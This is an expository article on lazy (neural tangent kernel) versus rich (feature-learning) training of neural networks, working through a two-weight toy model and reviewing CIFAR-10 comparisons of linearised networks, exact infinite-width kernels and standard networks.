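# Measuring the benefit of feature learning over kernel methods: learning rate, initialisation scale and width in lazy-versus-rich comparisons

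## Kernel methods, the tangent kernel and the two ways a network can train

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, usually in many small steps that each reduce the error, until the outputs match a set of examples. The network computes intermediate quantities, called features, between its input and its output. In an image classifier, features may respond to edges or textures. Many researchers credit the success of deep learning to the way these features improve during training, which they call feature learning. But a network can also fit its examples while its features barely change. It then behaves like a kernel method, an older and much better understood kind of algorithm that combines a fixed set of features.

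One way to test whether feature learning helps a network generalise, that is, make fewer errors on examples outside its training set, is to train the same network with and without it and compare the test errors. Researchers have run versions of this test since about 2018, with conflicting results. One difficulty is that the settings that switch a network between the two behaviours also change how well it trains. A gap in test error can therefore come from a badly chosen learning rate (the size of each training step) and have little to do with feature learning.

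### Kernel methods

A kernel method starts from a list of features φ₁(x), …, φ_p(x), functions of the input x that somebody chooses in advance, and predicts with a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_pφ_p(x)

Training changes only the weights w, but the prediction can still be a nonlinear function of x. With the features 1, x and x², for example, the prediction is quadratic in x but linear in the three weights. Linearity in the weights makes training easy because the squared loss, which sums the squared difference between prediction and target over the examples, is then convex in the weights. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum, and linear algebra can find one.

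The name comes from a shortcut. The solution depends on the features only through their inner products,

K(x, x′) = φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + … + φ_p(x)φ_p(x′),

and this function of two inputs is the kernel. One can read it as a measure of similarity. For the features 1, x and x² it equals 1 + xx′ + x²x′². Write X for the training inputs and Y for their targets. The predictor that fits the data exactly with the smallest weights is then

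f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y,

where K(X, X) is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. The list of features can be enormous, even infinite, because nobody has to write it out.

Multiplying the kernel by a constant leaves this prediction unchanged, because the constant cancels. Adding data does not change the kernel, so if the kernel assigns high similarity to inputs that the predictor must tell apart, the method needs many examples to compensate.

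### Linearising a network

A neural network f(x; θ), where θ stands for all its weights, is not linear in those weights, because the weights of one layer multiply the outputs of the layer before. But a smooth function looks straight from close up, and one can replace the network by its first-order Taylor expansion at the initial weights θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which lists how much the output changes per unit change in each weight. The linearised network is a kernel method plus a constant offset, the initial output. Its features are the entries of the gradient at the random initial weights, one for each weight, so they are fixed before training begins. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019) stress in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that these features generally depend nonlinearly on the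 input x, so the linearised network is generally nonlinear in x too.

The kernel that belongs to these features is the tangent kernel, or NTK (for neural tangent kernel):

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the tangent kernel Θ in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), and it describes the training of any network, linearised or not. Gradient descent changes the parameters by −η Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ), where η is the learning rate and ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on training example i. To first order, this changes the output at any input x by −η Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ), where Θ(x, xᵢ) is the inner product of ∇f(x; θ) and ∇f(xᵢ; θ). Each training example therefore moves the prediction at x in proportion to the tangent kernel between x and that example.

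In an ordinary network the gradients depend on the weights, so Θ changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that this change vanishes as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, when the weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian and each layer is multiplied by 1/√N, where the width N is the number of units in the layer. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that a wide enough finite network stays within a distance of order 1/√N of its linearisation throughout training, provided the learning rate is below a threshold. They also trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the tangent kernel shrank roughly as 1/N, faster than the theoretical bound of 1/√N.

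For squared loss, the linearised network has an exact solution. Lee and colleagues show that the error on the training inputs after time t is the initial error multiplied by exp(−ηΘ₀t), where η is the learning rate and Θ₀ is the matrix of initial kernel values. The part of the error along an eigenvector of Θ₀ with eigenvalue λ therefore decays as exp(−ηλt). Parts with large eigenvalues vanish early, but those with small ones may take a very long time, which matters a good deal when deciding when to stop training.

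### The lazy and the rich regime

Chizat and colleagues gave the name lazy training to the case in which a network and its linearisation stay close until training stops. In this lazy regime the tangent kernel stays almost constant and the network behaves like a kernel method. In the rich regime, also called the feature-learning regime, the tangent kernel and the hidden features change substantially. A network of finite width can lie anywhere between the two, and the usual gauge of its position is the kernel change,

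‖Θ_final − Θ₀‖ / ‖Θ₀‖,

the size of the difference between the final and the initial tangent kernel relative to the size of the initial one. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, measure size as the square root of the summed squares of the kernel values over all pairs of test inputs. A value of 0.01 indicates lazy training, and a value of 1 or more indicates rich training.

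Kernel change measures how much the kernel moves during training, and this movement need not be useful. If the kernel doubled everywhere, its kernel change would be 1, but a kernel method using it would make exactly the same predictions as before.

Why should any network be lazy? Chizat and colleagues give an argument that does not need neural networks at all. To fit the data, the output has to travel some distance to its targets. The weights must then move by roughly that distance divided by the size of the gradient. Moving the weights changes the gradient itself, at a rate given by the second derivative, the curvature. So the relative change in the gradient is about

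distance to target × curvature / gradient²

If this number is small, the model reaches its targets before its gradients change much, and training is lazy. Multiplying the output by a constant α multiplies the curvature by α and the squared gradient by α², so the number falls as 1/α as long as the distance to the target stays bounded. A large enough α therefore makes almost any differentiable model lazy, whatever its width.

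### Settings that move a network between the regimes

The constant α is the output scale. It is the most direct control, since it leaves the architecture and the initial weights alone. It does need a precaution. A network with random weights starts with random outputs, and multiplying those by 1,000 puts the starting point very far from the targets, which spoils the argument above. The remedy is centring, which means subtracting the initial output so that training starts from a prediction of zero:

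F(x; θ) = α [f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)]

The subtracted term is constant, so centring does not change the gradient or the tangent kernel. Geiger and colleagues found that training at α much larger than 1 did not converge without centring, and that centring made no difference for α around 1 or well below it. Another way to start from zero output is to combine two copies of the network with opposite signs, so that their outputs cancel. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, warn against setting the last layer's weights to zero for this purpose, because the lazy limit then has a different kernel, one that comes from the last layer only. They also had to switch to double precision for their laziest runs, because very lazy training changes each weight by a millionth or less, which is close to the resolution of 32-bit arithmetic.

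The size of the initial weights has much the same effect as the output scale. In a network whose layers only multiply by weights and set negative values to zero, multiplying every initial weight by c multiplies the output by c to the power L, where L is the number of weight matrices. Doubling the initial weights of a network with three weight matrices therefore raises its output eightfold. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) note in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that, for models of this kind, rescaling the initial weights and rescaling the output produce equivalent training dynamics. Training therefore becomes lazy when the initial weights are large and rich when they are small.

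Width matters because many units share the work. Suppose the output is α/√N times a weighted sum over N hidden units. The tangent kernel is then of order α², so a learning rate of η₀/α² makes the output move at a speed that does not depend on α. The gradient with respect to any single hidden unit carries a factor α/√N. Multiply the two, and each hidden unit moves at a speed of order η₀/(α√N). This is the reason for defining the richness as

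γ = 1/(α√N),

with larger values for richer training. At α = 1, a network of width 100 has γ = 0.1 and one of width 10,000 has γ = 0.01. To keep the wider network as rich as the narrower one, α has to fall to 0.1. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, points to the trap this sets: an experiment that fixes the output scale and varies the width also varies the richness, whether or not anybody meant it to.

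The learning rate does not appear in γ. When the rate is small, training follows a smooth path and the rate mostly determines how fast the network moves along it. A large rate can also cause an unstable step that moves a lazy network out of the region where its linearisation holds and into one with a different kernel. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a recent review by Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), accordingly attributes the regime of an infinitely wide network to the relation between initialisation scale, learning rate and width.

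### A network with two weights

A model small enough to solve by hand shows all of this at once. It has one input, fixed at 1, one hidden unit and two weights, u and v. The centred, scaled output is

F = α(uv − 1), with u = v = 1 at the start.

The target is 1 and the loss is ½(F − 1)². Atanasov and colleagues use models of this type, with one or two free weights, to explain the behaviour of full-sized networks. Here N = 1, so the richness γ is 1/α.

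At the start F = 0. Training succeeds when α(uv − 1) = 1, that is, when uv = 1 + 1/α. The two weights start equal and receive equal gradients, so they stay equal, and each ends at the square root of 1 + 1/α. The derivative of F is αv with respect to u and αu with respect to v, which makes the tangent kernel

Θ = α²(u² + v²).

The tangent kernel starts at 2α² and ends at 2α²(1 + 1/α). Its relative change is therefore exactly 1/α, which is 1% at α = 100, 100% at α = 1 and 10,000% at α = 0.01.

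The linearised version of this model is α[(u − 1) + (v − 1)], which omits only the product α(u − 1)(v − 1). At α = 100, each weight moves from 1 to about 1.005, and the linear part supplies 99.8% of the final output. At α = 0.01, each weight has to grow to about 10.05, and the linear part supplies only 18%.

Whether gradient descent can converge to a minimum depends on the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Lavie and colleagues show that, near a minimum, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires η < 2/λ. This limit is strictest for the largest eigenvalue, so gradient descent can settle into the minimum only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the sharpness.

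In the two-weight model, the sharpness at the solution is α²(u² + v²), which equals the tangent kernel. The second-derivative matrix has another term, but it is proportional to F − 1 and vanishes once F reaches the target. At the final weights, the sharpness is 2α(α + 1), so the largest stable learning rate is 1/(α(α + 1)).

| | α = 100 | α = 1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| uv at the solution | 1.01 | 2 | 101 |
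| Kernel change | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Sharpness at the solution | 20,200 | 4 | 0.0202 |
| Largest stable learning rate | about 0.0001 | 0.5 | about 99 |
| Steps to come within 1% of the target, at half the largest stable rate | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| The same, at a rate of 0.25 | diverges | 3 | about 1,800 |

The stable learning rates span a factor of about a million, but each version of the model trains in eight steps or fewer at a suitable rate. Suppose we tune the rate at α = 1, get 0.25, and use it for the other two versions. At α = 100, the first step takes each weight from 1 to 26 and the output from 0 to 67,500, and after the second step the output is about 2 × 10¹⁷. At α = 0.01, training is stable, but each weight grows by at most 0.25% per step, so the output needs roughly 900 steps to get halfway to the target and 1,800 to come within 1%. Even at a rate just under 0.5, the highest that α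 = 1 allows, it would need more than 400 steps to get halfway.

### Dividing by α²

Scaling a network's output by α multiplies its tangent kernel by α². In the lazy regime the kernel determines both the sharpness and the speed of learning, so for squared loss and plain gradient descent the usual remedy is to divide the learning rate by α², which cancels the increase. Dividing the loss by α² has the same effect because it shrinks every gradient by that factor, and both Chizat and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues do it this way. Karkada shows that this pairing of output scale and learning rate can reproduce training at any richness between the lazy limit and maximal-update parameterisation, the scaling under which features keep changing by a comparable amount as width grows.

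The rule works well on the lazy side. Starting from a learning rate of 0.25 at α = 1, it gives 0.000025 at α = 100, which is a quarter of the stable limit. At that rate, the two-weight model comes within 1% of its target in seven steps.

On the rich side, the rule sets the learning rate too high. At α = 0.01 it prescribes a rate of 2,500, about 25 times the stable limit, and the output jumps from 0 to 6.75 and then to about 138,000. The rule scales the rate to the kernel at the start of training, which is 0.0002 here, but this kernel grows 101-fold on the way to the solution, and the sharpness grows with it. For this model the stable rate at small α scales as 1/α; in deeper networks the exponent depends on the depth. Chizat and colleagues saw the same failure in an image classifier. With the loss divided by α² and the learning rate that worked best elsewhere, training diverged for every α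 below 1. The rule also fails under Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients and so largely undoes the division by α².

### What the experiments ask

The two-weight model has a single input, so it cannot be used to study generalisation. With more inputs, the question is whether the rich version of a network has lower test error than the lazy version or an exact kernel. An exact kernel here is a tangent kernel whose predictor is computed directly from the formula K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y, without training a network.

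Feature learning provably needs fewer examples than a kernel method in at least one case. Woodworth and colleagues analyse a linear predictor with d inputs that writes each coefficient as a difference of two squared weights. They start the paired weights equal, so the model's output starts at zero. With a large initial scale (the lazy case), training finds the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the data, which is the kernel solution. With a very small initial scale (the rich case), it finds those with the smallest sum of absolute values. This favours solutions with few non-zero entries, a preference no kernel method has. If the true answer uses only r of the d inputs, the rich solution needs on the order of r log d examples, and the lazy one on the order of d. For 5 relevant inputs out of 1,000, leaving constants aside, that means about 35 examples instead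 of 1,000. The rich solution is harder to reach, because getting near it takes an exponentially small initial scale, whereas a polynomially large one is enough to get very near the kernel solution.

The advantage in this example depends on the target. Lavie and colleagues expect feature learning to help more when the initial kernel is poorly aligned with the task. In Geiger and colleagues' tests, fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks tended to do better in the rich one.

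Woodworth and colleagues could make a clean comparison because they analysed gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, and ran it to convergence. In practice, training takes finite steps and stops at some point, so the experimenter must choose a learning rate and a stopping time for each side, and a poor choice can hurt either one. Solving the kernel problem exactly requires neither setting, but a lazily trained network matches that solution only after enough steps. If the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is 10,000 times the smallest, and the learning rate is half the stable limit, the slowest part of the error shrinks by a ten-thousandth per step and takes about 46,000 steps to fall to 1% of its starting size. A lazy network that stops earlier has not reached the kernel solution, and its test error may be higher or lower than the kernel's.

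A similar problem arises in the rich regime. When the two-weight model is trained for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.25, the run at α = 100 diverges and the run at α = 1 fits its target. The run at α = 0.01 has covered less than 1% of the distance to its target, and its kernel has so far changed by about 65%, compared with 100% at α = 1. These measurements would make the richest setting look like a poor learner and not especially rich.

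## Scaling up the output of an image classifier: Chizat, Oyallon and Bach

The output scale α became a common control for laziness through the work of Chizat and colleagues (2018, final version 2019). Several groups had just proved that very wide networks can fit their training data quickly while their weights hardly move, and some researchers hoped these proofs would explain the success of deep learning. Chizat and colleagues traced the result to a scaling factor that the other groups had built into their networks, often without comment. They doubted that a network whose weights hardly move would perform well, so they made an ordinary image classifier lazier and lazier and measured its accuracy.

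### The criterion for laziness

Chizat and colleagues derive the rule that training is lazy when distance to target × curvature / gradient² is small by asking what one small step of gradient descent does to the loss and to the gradient. Collect the network's outputs on all training examples in a vector f(θ₀) and the targets in a vector y. Write Df for the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, D²f for the second derivatives and F for the loss. A step with learning rate η reduces the loss by a fraction of about

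η‖∇F‖² / F

and changes Df by a fraction of at most

η‖∇F‖ ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖.

If the first fraction is much larger than the second, the loss disappears before the derivatives have changed much. The learning rate cancels from the comparison. For squared loss, ‖∇F‖ is roughly ‖Df‖ times the distance to the targets, and the condition becomes κ ≪ 1, where

κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖².

Chizat and colleagues call κ the inverse relative scale. In the two-weight model above it equals 1/(2α), half the kernel change.

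As before, κ falls as 1/α for a centred model of any fixed width.

Width also has an effect, through the factor in front of the sum over hidden units. Suppose a network with one hidden layer multiplies that sum by c. Its curvature is of order c and its squared gradient is of order Nc², because all N units contribute, so κ is of order 1/(Nc). With c = 1/√N, the usual choice in proofs about wide networks, κ shrinks as 1/√N and the network becomes lazy as it widens. With c = 1/N, κ stays of order 1 at any width. In the notation used here, c is α/√N, so κ is of the same order as the richness γ. The lecture notes *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) also conclude that an infinitely wide network need not be lazy.

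Chizat and colleagues also prove that, for squared loss, the outputs of a scaled model and its linearisation differ after K steps by at most about K²κ times the initial error. This bound is loose for long training runs. Their image classifier trained for roughly 27,000 steps, so K² is about 7 × 10⁸, and the bound is informative only if κ is below about 10⁻⁹. A second theorem covers unlimited training time, but the α it requires grows as the inverse cube of the smallest singular value of Df. The squares of Df's singular values are the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel. A small κ means that the gradient will barely change, but κ contains only the largest singular value, so it cannot be used to predict how long the slowest parts of the error will take to vanish.

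### A teacher with three hidden units

Before turning to images, Chizat and colleagues tested generalisation on artificial data. They trained a student network with 50 hidden units on labels produced by a fixed teacher network with 3. All the hidden units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The training set was 1,000 random points on the unit sphere in 100 dimensions. The student's units started in pairs with opposite signs, so its initial output was exactly zero.

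This experiment varied τ², the variance of the initial weights. In a network with two layers of weights, multiplying τ² by some factor has the same effect as multiplying α by that factor. Raising τ from 0.1 to 2 is therefore equivalent to increasing the output scale α 400-fold.

Averaged over ten runs, the test loss rose with τ and levelled off at the loss of the linearised student. A lazy student could have done badly only because it trained for too long, since early stopping is a well-known way to keep kernel methods from overfitting. Chizat and colleagues therefore also plotted the lowest test loss each run reached during training.

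A smaller version in two dimensions, with 15 examples and 20 hidden units, shows the difference. At τ = 0.1 the student's units moved until they lined up with the teacher's, while at τ = 2 each unit moved only slightly. Both students reached nearly zero training loss. The tangent kernel explains why the lazy solution generalises poorly. With many hidden units and inputs on the sphere, the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, so it treats all 100 directions alike, although the teacher's output depends on only three of them. A student that moves its units can find those three directions, whereas a kernel method has to spread its examples over all 100.

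In a further experiment, Chizat and colleagues dropped the pairing and made the student wider. Test error rose with width when the factor was 1/√N but stayed relatively close to zero when it was 1/N, so width alone did not cause the poor results. In another experiment, they trained the student on fresh examples at every step, in batches of 200. Students with a large τ settled at a higher loss than those with a small τ. At intermediate values, the loss was still falling when training stopped, so the level at which it would have settled is unknown.

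This is good evidence that feature learning can improve generalisation, because the lazy student matches the linearised one and the paired initialisation rules out the initial output as a cause. But the target favours feature learning by construction, since it depends on so few directions. Woodworth and colleagues raise a different concern about this kind of initialisation: the pairing hides how enormous the outputs of individual hidden units become as the initial weights grow, and nobody trains real networks that way. This concern applies more to the student network than to the image classifier, where α multiplies only the final output.

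### VGG-11 with α from 1 to 10⁷

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. The network was VGG-11, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Chizat and colleagues centred its output, multiplied it by α and divided the squared loss by α². They trained the network for 70 epochs (passes through the training set) at each power of ten from α = 1, which is ordinary training, to α = 10⁷.

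They chose the initial learning rate from powers of ten, and a rate of 1 gave the best test accuracy at every α. This is reasonable for the lazy side, where dividing the loss by α² keeps the speed of learning the same. The number of epochs is more of a problem, because they set it so that accuracy levelled off at α = 1 and then used it for every other α.

To check whether a network was lazy, they measured the stability of activations. A ReLU is on for a given image if its input is positive and off otherwise. The stability of activations is the share of unit–image pairs, over the test images, that are in the same state after training as before, averaged over the layers. If many units switch, the gradients have certainly changed, but a network where few switch may still be far from lazy, because the weights can change a lot without switching any unit. For example, if the hidden unit in the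 two-weight model is a ReLU, it stays on throughout training, so stability is 100% at every α, but at α = 0.01 the tangent kernel still grows 101-fold. Chizat and colleagues describe values near 100% as a strong indicator of linearisation, which is fair for large α, where theory already predicts that the weights hardly move.

Accuracy dropped significantly as α rose and then reached a plateau. The plateau is further evidence of laziness, because once a centred network follows its linearisation, α no longer affects its predictions. But the lazy networks also did badly on their training images, with a training loss far from zero at every α of 10 or more.

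### Making the networks wider

A reviewer of the paper by Chizat and colleagues pointed out that the theory of lazy training is about very wide networks, so the poor accuracy of a normal-sized network with a large α may not be evidence about them. In their *Response to reviewers for the paper*, Chizat and colleagues reported a new run of VGG-11 with eight times as many channels in each layer, which multiplies the number of weights by about 64. The reviewer then raised the paper's score.

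The final paper added a ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, at seven times its normal width. Chizat and colleagues linearised both networks by setting α to 10⁷. This time they used cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, and chose separate learning rates of 0.01 for standard training and 1 for the linearised networks. They stopped training when test accuracy had stabilised. The stability of activations in the linearised networks was 100%.

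| Method on CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, standard | 99.4 | 91.0 |
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| Random fixed features | not given | 84.2 |
| Hand-designed fixed features | not given | 82.3 |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| Wide ResNet, linearised | 55.0 | 56.7 |

The linearised networks were 28 points worse than the standard ones for VGG-11 and 34 points worse for ResNet. The two middle rows of the table are evidence against crediting all of this to feature learning. They come from earlier work by other groups, who trained only a linear predictor on fixed features, without the data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) that Chizat and colleagues used in their sweep over α. The better of these methods reached 84.2%, which is 22.5 points above the linearised VGG-11 and only 5.5 points below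 the standard one. Most of the 28-point gap therefore has to do with this particular linearised network and how it trained, since other fixed features can do much better.

### Training accuracy of 55% and 61%

The linearised networks misclassified about 40% of their own training images, while a kernel predictor that fits the data exactly would misclassify none. Chizat and colleagues found this high error surprising because a linearised network has far more weights than equations to satisfy. They attributed it to poor conditioning, meaning that the largest eigenvalues of the tangent kernel are much larger than the smallest.

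In an appendix, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach computed the eigenvalues for VGG-11 on 500 images, which gives 5,000 eigenvalues because the network has ten outputs per image. The ten largest (0.2%) are about ten times larger than the rest, which fall roughly as 1/i, where i is the position in the ranking. Images made of random pixels gave a similar pattern, so the pattern comes from the network, not the photographs.

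On those 500 images, the largest eigenvalue is about 5,000 times the smallest. If the 1/i pattern continues to all 50,000 training images, the ratio grows to about 450,000. By a rough calculation, plain gradient descent at half the largest stable learning rate would then need about two million steps to reduce the slowest part of the error to 1% of its starting size. Chizat and colleagues used momentum, which adds a share of the previous step to each new one and might cut this to about 200,000 steps. Their 70-epoch runs lasted about 27,000 steps, with a learning rate that shrank along the way. A network can classify many images correctly before the slowest part of its error is gone, but these runs were probably far from the kernel solution.

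The standard network starts with the same tangent kernel, apart from a constant factor, but wide versions of it fit more than 99% of the training images. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) gives the likely reason. Gradient descent succeeds if the tangent kernel is well conditioned along the training path, even if the kernel changes. In the rich regime, the kernel can become better conditioned. Faster training is a benefit of feature learning, but it is distinct from better generalisation, and the 28-point gap includes both.

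Other groups have had the same problem. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) reports on a linearised convolutional network that averages its last layer over all image positions, a design with especially poor conditioning. After more than 10 million steps, with various learning rates and regularisation strengths, its training accuracy was still below 90% and its test accuracy was about 70%. The infinitely wide version did better. *Taylorized Training* (2020) reports more generally that linearised networks of practical size often do significantly worse than infinitely wide ones, so some of the shortfall may come from finite width.

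*Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks* (2026) separates the solver from the model on a different kind of problem, by comparing an iterative method with a direct solution of the same linearised problem. The iterative method fell further behind as the conditioning got worse. Its results changed little when the calculation switched from single to double precision, so rounding errors were probably not what held it back.

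### A linearised network that nearly fits

*On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (Samarin, Roth and Belius, 2020) comes closer to showing how much of the gap would remain if the lazy model trained properly. Samarin, Roth and Belius trained the first-order Taylor expansion of LeNet, a small convolutional network, directly with squared loss, without using α. They then repeated the comparison with networks up to 60 times wider. All the CIFAR-10 results below come from runs of 100 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.1.

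| Width of LeNet | Linearised: training (%) | Linearised: test (%) | Standard: training (%) | Standard: test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 42.9 | 42.3 | 92.0 | 62.5 |
| 10 times | 68.0 | 57.7 | 99.9 | 77.4 |
| 25 times | 81.2 | 62.2 | 100 | 78.9 |
| 60 times | 94.1 | 65.6 | 100 | 78.8 |

At normal width, the linearised LeNet has too few weights to fit arbitrary targets, however well conditioned the problem is. It has about 60,000 weights, but fitting ten outputs on 50,000 images means satisfying 500,000 equations. For the wider networks, Samarin and colleagues found that the equations had a low effective rank, meaning that a few large singular values dominate. They suspect that this makes it hard to reach 100% training accuracy.

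At 60 times the normal width, the linearised network fits most of its training images but is still 13.2 points behind on the test set. Between 25 and 60 times the normal width, its training accuracy rose by 12.9 points but its test accuracy by only 3.4, so fitting the last 6% of images would probably not close the gap. This is better evidence for a benefit of feature learning than the 28-point gap on VGG-11, but it is not conclusive, because each number comes from a single run and the width changes along with the training accuracy. The benefit also depends on the task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the gap was 6 points at normal width and 0.5 at 60 times that width.

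The architecture also matters. Chizat and colleagues mention a specially designed convolutional network whose exact infinite-width kernel reached 77.4% accuracy without data augmentation, far above their own linearised networks. They leave open whether ordinary architectures could do as well when linearised.

### The standard network is not lazy

Poor training does not undermine Chizat and colleagues' main claim that lazy training does not explain the success of image classifiers. If the standard VGG-11 were lazy, it would follow its linearisation step by step, including the slow progress on the training images. With the same learning rate, loss and number of steps, the two would reach nearly the same accuracy, however far both were from converging. They did not, so the standard network had left the lazy regime. Giving both models the same training schedule is the right design for this question.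 The same numbers are problematic as a measure of how much feature learning improves generalisation, because for that purpose each model should train until it has converged or reached its own best stopping time.

Chizat and colleagues also report no accuracies for α below 1, because those runs diverged at the learning rate of 1. Accuracy fell as they raised α from 1 (ordinary training) towards the lazy regime, but it might have risen if they had lowered α below 1 and used a smaller learning rate. In Woodworth and colleagues' experiments with deep networks, the standard initialisation was right at the edge of the lazy regime. If the same holds for VGG-11, most of the rich regime lies below α = 1.

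## Exact infinite-width kernels against finite networks: Arora and colleagues, Lee and colleagues

The linearised networks that Chizat and colleagues trained did not fit their own training images, so their test accuracy is weak evidence about how well a kernel method can do. One way to avoid this problem is to replace the lazy network with the exact kernel of an infinitely wide network. At infinite width the tangent kernel no longer depends on the random initial weights, and researchers can compute it directly for many architectures.

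The relevant measure is then the feature-learning gap, which is the test error of the exact kernel predictor minus that of the finite network trained on the same data. A positive gap means that the network did better. The name implies that feature learning causes the gap, but the two predictors also differ in other ways, some of which matter just as much.

### Computing the kernel

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, gave the first efficient algorithm for computing this kernel exactly for convolutional networks. The fully connected case is simpler and shows the idea. Take two inputs of length 1 whose inner product is ρ, and pass both through an infinitely wide layer of ReLUs with random weights. If the layer rescales its activations so that their length stays 1, their inner product is

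S(ρ) = [ρ(π − arccos ρ) + √(1 − ρ²)] / π.

The calculation also needs the function

D(ρ) = (π − arccos ρ) / π,

which is twice the probability that a random unit is on for both inputs. The tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer is

Θ = ρ D(ρ) + S(ρ).

The term ρ D(ρ) comes from the hidden-layer weights and S(ρ) from the output weights. Two identical inputs give Θ = 2, and inputs at right angles give 1/π, or about 0.32. For each further layer, Θ is the previous Θ multiplied by the new D, plus the new S, where the new D and S are evaluated at the previous S instead of ρ.

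Computing the kernel takes much more work for convolutional networks. A filter looks at patches of an image, so the algorithm has to track the similarity between positions in one image and positions in the other. If the network averages its last layer over all positions (global average pooling), the algorithm has to track every pair of positions. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions, so each pair of images has about a million pairs of positions at every layer. According to *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, the full dataset takes around 1,200 hours of GPU time. Solving the equations afterwards takes little computation by comparison, since the table of kernel values for 50,000 training images fits into 20 gigabytes. The time to compute the kernel grows with the square of the number of images, so a training set with 20 altered copies of each image takes 400 times as long.

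Rounding errors can still affect the exact solution. With pooling, the smallest eigenvalues of the kernel drop below the rounding noise of 32-bit arithmetic at around 10,000 images. These kernel predictors therefore need 64-bit arithmetic or a ridge term, a form of regularisation that adds a constant to the diagonal of K(X, X).

### Arora and colleagues: 77.4% on CIFAR-10

Arora and colleagues compared kernels and networks of the same architecture at five depths. One version of the architecture flattened its last layer into a vector, and the other used global average pooling. The kernels and networks both used squared loss and no data augmentation, and the networks had no batch normalisation, dropout or weight decay.

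| Layers | Flattened: kernel (%) | Flattened: network (%) | Pooled: kernel (%) | Pooled: network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 63.8 |
| 4 | 65.5 | 60.2 | 75.9 | 80.9 |
| 6 | 66.0 | 64.1 | 76.7 | 83.8 |
| 11 | 65.9 | 69.5 | 77.4 | 82.9 |
| 21 | 64.1 | 75.6 | 77.1 | 83.3 |

The best kernel reached 77.4%, 10 points above the previous best fixed kernel and 5.5 points below the matching network. This gap is far smaller than the 28 and 34 points that Chizat and colleagues found for linearised VGG and ResNet networks, but it depends heavily on depth. For flattened networks, the kernel is 4.5 points better at three layers and 11.5 points worse at 21, almost entirely because the network improves with depth and the kernel does not.

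Arora and colleagues trained the three-layer flattened network for 3,000 epochs at each of three learning rates (0.1, 1 and 10), but it never fitted its training set. Poor optimisation may therefore explain at least part of its deficit.

Arora and colleagues kept their networks' initial output small by multiplying the output by 0.05, rather than by centring the networks. Their proof that a very wide network matches the kernel also uses a small factor, but it requires the width to grow as the factor shrinks. If we treat the 1,024 channels per layer as the width, the richness γ = 1/(α√N) is about 0.6 with the factor and 0.03 without it. The factor therefore made the finite network about 20 times richer, which may have contributed to its lead.

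Arora and colleagues also tested whether a finite network's gradients can replace the exact kernel. They used the gradients of random 128-channel networks as fixed features to distinguish aeroplanes from cars. With 11 layers and pooling, these features gave 56.6% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while the exact kernel gave 95.4%. Without pooling, the figures were 87.8% and 93.1%.

### A larger comparison on CIFAR-10

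Jaehoon Lee and colleagues at Google ran a much larger comparison in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*. They used a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 units and two convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels, one ending in flattening and the other in pooling. In the base case, they trained each network with squared loss, no regularisation and a learning rate low enough for a wide network to follow its linearisation. They then added common training practices, separately and in combination, and chose the settings using 5,000 held-out images.

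In the base case, the fully connected network reached 46.2% and its exact tangent kernel 58.3%. The flattened convolutional network reached 60.7% and its kernel 66.8%. Only the pooled network did better than its kernel, with 80.6% against 77.0%. These figures are for the NTK parameterisation, which Jacot and colleagues used in their proof.

The table below gives the feature-learning gap, computed from the team's scores, after various changes to one side or both.

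| Gap on CIFAR-10, in points (positive: network better) | Fully connected | Flattened | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | −12.1 | −6.1 | +3.6 |
| Network with weight decay, early stopping and a large learning rate | −2.8 | +10.7 | +5.4 |
| Kernel with whitened images | −13.5 | −9.1 | −2.6 |
| Both with whitened images | −14.8 | −8.4 | +0.5 |
| Average of 64 networks | −0.2 | +4.5 | +8.2 |
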